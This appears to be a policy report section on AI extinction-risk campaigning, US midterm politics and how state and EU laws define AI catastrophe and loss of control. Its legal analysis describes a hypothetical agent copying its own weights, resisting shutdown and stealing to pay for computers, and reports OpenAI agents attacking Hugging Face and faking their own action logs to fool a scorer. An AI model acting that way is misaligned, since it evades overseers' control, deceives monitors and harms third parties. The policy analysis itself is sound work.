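ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has had more success with legislators than the message tests would suggest. In August 2026 *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of the group's website, still reported a little over 125 supporters among British lawmakers, and it listed more than 30 in Canada. ControlAI had briefed over 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany since November 2024, and said it had helped tens of thousands of people contact their representatives.

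The British supporters come from several parties and include the Conservative former AI minister Viscount Camrose, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. Even if all 125 sit at Westminster, they are fewer than one in ten of its members.

ControlAI says that most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. If so, they resemble the newcomers in the Harvard audience, who were the most likely to change their minds. A briefing also leaves time for questions, while Trippenbach's respondents saw a line of text. But legislators who are willing to meet a group that warns of extinction may already be open to the idea, and signing a statement commits them to little.

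The campaign's figures cannot show whether the word "extinction" won the signatures. Unlike Schiff and Schiff's emails to state legislators, they include no comparison between messages, so a campaign about jobs or cyberattacks that put the same effort into meetings might have won as many signatures or more. Neither Britain nor Canada has passed the ban that ControlAI wants.

### Members of Congress who use the language

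Some US legislators now describe AI in catastrophic terms themselves. In a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity". Greg Casar, who sponsors the bill in the House, said that superintelligence in the hands of the wrong people or a rogue AI could kill countless people.

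The bill shows how the framing can affect drafting. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the banned technology in two ways. One definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The other covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Lawyers could argue that models already on sale meet the second definition. The press release gives a narrower description, of AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Voters who support a ban because they fear a catastrophe might be surprised if it also covered chatbots.

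Sanders argues from actual events as well as predictions of catastrophe. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that his office justified the bill by citing the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and one at Meta, where a model mistakenly given internet access hacked another company during a test. Some AI company employees also endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that one of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path.

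In late November, after Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society to AI, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". Common Dreams quotes her alongside Sanders, who cited Geoffrey Hinton and asked the new Democratic majority for a pause, a ban on superintelligence and a national moratorium on data centres. Other politicians use the warnings mainly to attack the rich. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech, "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction."

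Warnings from inside the companies gave these politicians quotations and a reason to speak, but it is less clear that the warnings changed anyone's position. Sanders had attacked powerful corporations for decades before he took up superintelligence, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The catastrophic framing suits what they already wanted to do about large technology companies. A legislator who switched from opposing AI regulation to supporting it because of the risk of extinction would be much better evidence of persuasion.

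### Polls before and after September

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. In polling from the same year, about 60% supported a six-month pause in AI development. If those figures are comparable, some people wanted a pause for reasons other than fear of extinction. In July 2023, 70% of American voters endorsed the Center for AI Safety's statement calling extinction risk a global priority, though it is easy to agree that a problem should be a priority when nobody mentions what it would displace.

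Two years later, Trippenbach and colleagues found little sign that public concern had grown. About 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, much as before, but AI ranked low when people compared it with war, climate change or unemployment. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base when the 2023 statement came out and soon fell back. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread that a 16-year-old in California had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that searches are a crude measure, but news of this one death seems to have increased searches more than years of warnings about human extinction.

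Many people saw the extinction warning that accompanied Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, but the polls published around that time cannot be used to measure its effect. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported eight days later that Americans had become more concerned about AI over the past year, but the concern was about the environment. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That question did not mention extinction, and voters had also spent the year hearing about data centres and AI-enabled hacking. A pollster would have had to ask the same question about extinction shortly before and after the September warnings to isolate their effect.

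### The November midterms

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in the election, Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek event that restrictions passed in both Democratic and Republican areas, with little difference between them.

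AI's effect on the races for Congress is harder to judge, because poll results vary with the question asked. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1% of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote, the lowest figure for any issue on his list. But *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC's exit poll 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. These results can both be true, because somebody who votes mainly on the cost of living may also blame data centres for the electricity bill.

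Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 Americans, 65% of whom opposed a data centre in their community. Opponents were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology, though the researchers don't claim that one caused the other. When opponents explained their views in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers, the only one of these categories that might include a fear of extinction.

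Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry because they felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". This complaint is much closer to the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to a takeover like Skynet's.

Campaign spending is weak evidence of which message worked. Public First, a pro-regulation group that Anthropic partly funds, spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. NDTV Profit points out that many of those were in safe seats. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that in competitive races most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency groups went to losing candidates. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's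 AI safety law, also lost his primary, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him.

Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote prominent state AI laws, won seats in the House. They and their allies still face a Senate where most bills need 60 votes and a president who can veto whatever passes. Opponents need to win at only one of these stages to stop a bill.

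### What the language gains and loses

The best argument for apocalyptic language is that no milder message leads to the same remedy. A campaign about jobs may produce retraining schemes, and one about children may produce age limits for chatbots. Neither gives a legislator a reason to pause the training of a model that no customer has used. People who think extinction is likely therefore have to mention it at some point if they want a measure like that.

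Strong language can also widen the range of policies that politicians are willing to discuss. In 2023 campaigners asked for a six-month pause, and in 2026 Senator Sanders proposed a permanent ban with prison sentences. Compulsory audits look moderate by comparison. After the election Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, called for a federal agency able to evaluate AI systems before release, and he did not want to get there one issue at a time. But opponents of regulation can also use the proposed ban against milder measures. Marc Hyden of the R Street Institute uses the Sanders bill as an example of where fear of AI leads, and an opponent of audits could present them as the first step towards a ban.

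Trippenbach and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that campaigners start with everyday harms and push for laws that also help against catastrophes. A teenager's suicide could lead to compulsory safety tests, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. They concede that such a campaign might win only parental controls. A law that required tests only before a chatbot goes on sale would also not cover internal models like the one at OpenAI.

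The limited evidence on AI does not support the common warning that talk of extinction makes people fatalistic, so that they see no point in regulation because they expect to die anyway. In the Harvard audience, estimates of the danger and agreement that it should be a global priority rose together. However, that audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and nobody checked whether they did anything about it afterwards.

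Disbelief is a better-supported worry, since the existential messages came last in the October 2025 test and Trump got a laugh out of marching robots. Polarisation is another. Opposition to data centres crosses party lines in America, where 52% of Republicans are against having one nearby, but the members of Congress who talk most about superintelligence are Democrats or, like Sanders, vote with them. If Democrats take up extinction as their issue and Republicans call it a "hoax", voters may choose a side without considering the argument. The political mix of ControlAI's British supporters suggests that this is avoidable, at least in a country where no party leader has made the issue a test of loyalty.

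Campaigners use dates to create urgency, but dates are also the most predictable danger to their credibility. Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, and ControlAI says that superintelligence could arrive before 2030. If the year passes without a disaster, that does not refute a speaker who said "could", but opponents will quote the year anyway, as Hyden quotes the prophecies about 2012. Campaigners can reduce this risk by tying their demands to an event instead of a date, as Karnofsky's "if-then" commitments do, but they lose some urgency. Hinton's year will end in late 2027, when the Congress elected in November 2026 will still have more than a year left in its term.

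## How do AI laws define catastrophe?

Legislators, unlike campaigners, have to decide how many deaths would count as an AI catastrophe, because a company needs to know whether it must file a report, and a court may have to rule on whether it should have filed one. California, New York and Illinois have chosen the same figures, while the European Union has not set any.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

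California's law, SB 53, came first. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of these things:

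1. Giving expert-level help to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. Evading the control of its developer or user.

The last item addresses the fear of losing control of AI, but an escape counts only if it could cause casualties or losses on that scale. The definition does not depend on whether anyone could regain control afterwards. The law also uses the phrase "loss of control", without defining it, in its list of incidents that companies must report.

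The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the definition, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the versions "virtually identical".

The EU's AI Act uses the term *systemic risk*, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, repeats the Act's definition. A systemic risk is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole".

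The code lists four risks that companies must always assess, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no minimum number of victims. It attributes the risk to causes such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking, several of which also appear in the usual argument for expecting AI to escape human control. The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

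| Law | Harm threshold | Developers covered | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Those whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 |
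| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same, for models with a link to New York | As in California, but report within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement every two years | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | As in California, but report within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement and hire an independent auditor every year | Signed July 2026; in force 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
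| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No figure; "significant impact" on the EU market | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to be those above 10^25 operations | Assess systemic risks and reduce them to an acceptable level; report serious incidents | Rules from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The framework that the three states require is a plan for finding and managing catastrophic risks. Each company chooses its own thresholds for deciding that a model is dangerous. Illinois also requires audits, which have "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers there will still pick their own auditors, as the companies that signed the White House accord do. But neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the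 developer must publish the auditor's report with any necessary redactions.

In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity is probably a bigger deterrent.

### One incident under two definitions

Suppose a company sells a frontier model in both California and Europe. An agent running on the model copies the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to rented computers. The agent keeps running there for three weeks while the company tries to shut it down, and it steals from business accounts to pay the rent. Forty firms lose a total of $300 million, and nobody is hurt.

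Under the Code of Practice this is a loss of control, because people could not shut the model down. The company would probably have to report it quickly. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code's glossary also uses the term "self-exfiltration" for a model taking its own weights out of secure storage.

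In California the company might have nothing to report. SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents". Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but $300 million is well short of the $1 billion threshold. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company would therefore probably have 15 days to report the incident if the agent hid the copying, but could probably stay silent if the agent openly ignored commands to shut down. New York and Illinois define these incidents the same way, so only the deadline would change.

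Legislators deliberately narrowed this part of SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one amendment limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Companies therefore don't have to report every false alarm, but officials may not hear about an escape until it has hurt someone.

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so any duty to report the attack depended on the clause about deception, which might or might not apply. Some of the agents had faked entries in the records of their own actions. OpenAI could argue that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that the scorer was not part of the company's controls or monitoring. It could also cite the clause's exclusion for deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but an official could reply that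 the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception.

The EU's AI Act has a different gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI had no plan to release the model behind most of the attack. California's SB 53 covers internal use. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model will evade oversight inside the company, and the developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. California's law is therefore better suited to a dangerous model that never leaves the laboratory, while the EU's is better suited to an escape that does limited damage. The European Commission could not have enforced its rules against OpenAI in July anyway, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

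### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had tried a year earlier with SB 1047. Its opponents attacked it as a response to science fiction, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later. This sequence alone does not show that Wiener succeeded because he toned down the apocalyptic language.

The language did become milder in some respects. Wiener named the new bill the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and built it around the official *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report's emphasis on transparency and reporting "perhaps gave the green light" for the bill. The bill's findings begin with the benefits of AI for medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science, and do not mention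 extinction or superintelligence.

But SB 53's findings also warn of catastrophic risks from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. SB 1047, the earlier bill, used the less dramatic term "critical harm". The idea of a machine acting on its own was the part of SB 1047 most likely to sound like science fiction, and SB 53 refers to it more directly.

The duties changed much more. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required an outside audit every year. If a violation led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum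 would have been $10 million.

SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing dangerous models and no compulsory audit, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A developer that writes a weak plan, describes it honestly and follows it may well comply. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a "stricter version" of the new law, which if anything understates the difference. In Casper and colleagues' terms, Wiener replaced a bill that contained a good deal of substantive regulation with one that is nearly all process regulation.

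OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic said, after obtaining amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright, though some trade groups still objected. According to the law's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Much of SB 53 therefore required them to continue what they were already doing and required their competitors to do the same.

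Newsom's veto message does not support the science-fiction explanation either. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main complaint was that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use, and so might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. SB 53 also selects models by computing power, so it did not fix the problem he described. Perhaps the problem mattered less to him because SB 53 imposed lighter duties, or perhaps it was never his main reason for the veto.

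The comparison cannot isolate the effect of framing, because Wiener changed the wording and the duties at the same time. Newsom also now had a report from experts he had asked for advice, and the federal government had turned against safety rules, which gave California more reason to write its own. To measure the effect of wording, researchers would need a randomised test like Schiff and Schiff's, with one bill described in different ways. The Californian case shows only that a governor who had vetoed one bill on catastrophic risk was willing to sign another that named loss of control as a danger, at least when it cost companies little.

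Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois treated it as one, which probably explains why all three laws use identical figures, including the threshold of more than 50 people. The states have found it harder to agree on the duties attached to the definition. New York passed its own bill in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, and its governor then negotiated changes with lawmakers, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts. These negotiations removed the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, though Illinois later included audits in its own law.

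The sponsors of an Illinois AI bill gave legislators different reasons to support it. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen said she wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The Daily Herald reported that Representative Daniel Didech compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments had made safe without banning them, and said the harms in question were not theoretical.

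### What the definitions leave out

These laws count both a disaster that injures 51 people and human extinction as catastrophes. A practical advantage is that an official can enforce the law without believing in an AI takeover. Even the superforecasters thought a disaster on at least the smaller scale was more likely than not by 2050, although the states count only single incidents of the kinds listed in their laws. The disadvantage is that a company's duties are no stricter when the danger is to all of humanity than when it is to one factory. A company may set several levels of risk in its framework, but the states do not require it to.

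The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly. Suppose conversations with one chatbot contribute to 60 suicides over two years. That is more than 50 deaths, but they don't come from a single incident, and encouraging despair is not on the list of things the model must have done. Gradual loss of control falls outside the definition for similar reasons, since no model evades anyone's control if companies and governments willingly hand over one decision after another.

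This omission is partly unavoidable, because a duty to report within 72 hours needs a datable event, and a gradual loss of human influence doesn't happen on a particular date. Laws on employment, tax or competition may address it better. But anyone who reads the state definitions as a complete list of how AI could go badly wrong will overlook this gradual loss.

The EU definition leaves more room for slow harm. Recital 110 of the AI Act, quoted in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU's technology commissioner, includes negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security. The code instructs companies to consider public mental health and concentrations of power when they list risks, and to consider whether a harm could cascade or be irreversible. These provisions partly address the systemic risks that Kolt found missing from the draft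 Act.

The EU's wording is vaguer. Two companies could look at the same evidence about a chatbot's effect on elections and disagree about whether it had a "significant impact" on the EU market. Each company also sets its own criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable. A $1 billion threshold is easier to apply because a lawyer can tell a client whether a loss was above or below it.

Harm that nobody foresaw is even harder to write into a law. The states' definition of catastrophic risk covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk, so it excludes true black swans. This is fair to companies, which could not easily plan for a disaster nobody had imagined. The definition also gives regulators a reason to support exercises like the one Carpenter and colleagues propose, since a published scenario makes it harder to claim later that a disaster was unforeseeable. The AI Act refers to "actual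 or reasonably foreseeable" effects, and the word "actual" lets it cover a surprise once it has happened. The states partly fill this gap by requiring a report of any loss of control that causes death or injury, whether or not anybody could have predicted it.

Some of the exclusions are deliberate. New York and Illinois do not count falls in share prices as property damage, so a stock-market crash caused by AI would not qualify. Without this rule, a fall in one large company's shares could meet the $1 billion threshold. Nvidia's shares lost far more than that after DeepSeek's announcement in January 2025, although no AI model had carried out an attack. All three states also exclude risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, which applies the idea of marginal risk that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to legislators.

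The threshold for computing power may become the most outdated part of the state laws. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the laws will not apply to those models. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but it does not have to review the definition of a catastrophic risk.

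### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress can override state laws through *pre-emption*. The Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation and threatened to withhold federal money from states that resisted, but Congress rejected the proposal (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, *Regulating AI*, 2026). The Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025.

Trump has since relied on executive orders, including the December 2025 order directing officials to challenge burdensome state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but federal officials can sue a state or attach conditions to grants, and that prospect may discourage legislators who have not yet acted. The order did not stop Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315 seven months later. In November 2026, TVW reported that the industry still faced no strict federal mandate.

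The federal bills define the danger differently. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban systems based on their capabilities, so it would apply before any harm occurred. The bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns would apply only after a dangerous breach by an AI system. Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Trump can veto whatever the new Democratic majorities pass.

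All three states let officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. Companies can then follow the federal standards instead, though New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits, so its law is the hardest of the three to replace this way.

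Under these clauses, a company that chooses to follow designated federal guidance and then fails to do so breaks state law, even if the guidance was voluntary. If the reporting standards the Super Intelligence Force is working on are strict enough, California could enforce them against companies that had opted in, but the federal government could not. The White House accord is no substitute for those standards because it sets no standard for reporting incidents to the government.

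Congress could also override the state laws without replacing them, which would remove the definition of catastrophe and the duties from American law. Even if Congress leaves the state laws in place, many other states may never adopt the definition. Migineishvili and colleagues found that reports by AI committees in 18 states consistently emphasised benefits over risks and tended to discuss the risks only briefly. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.
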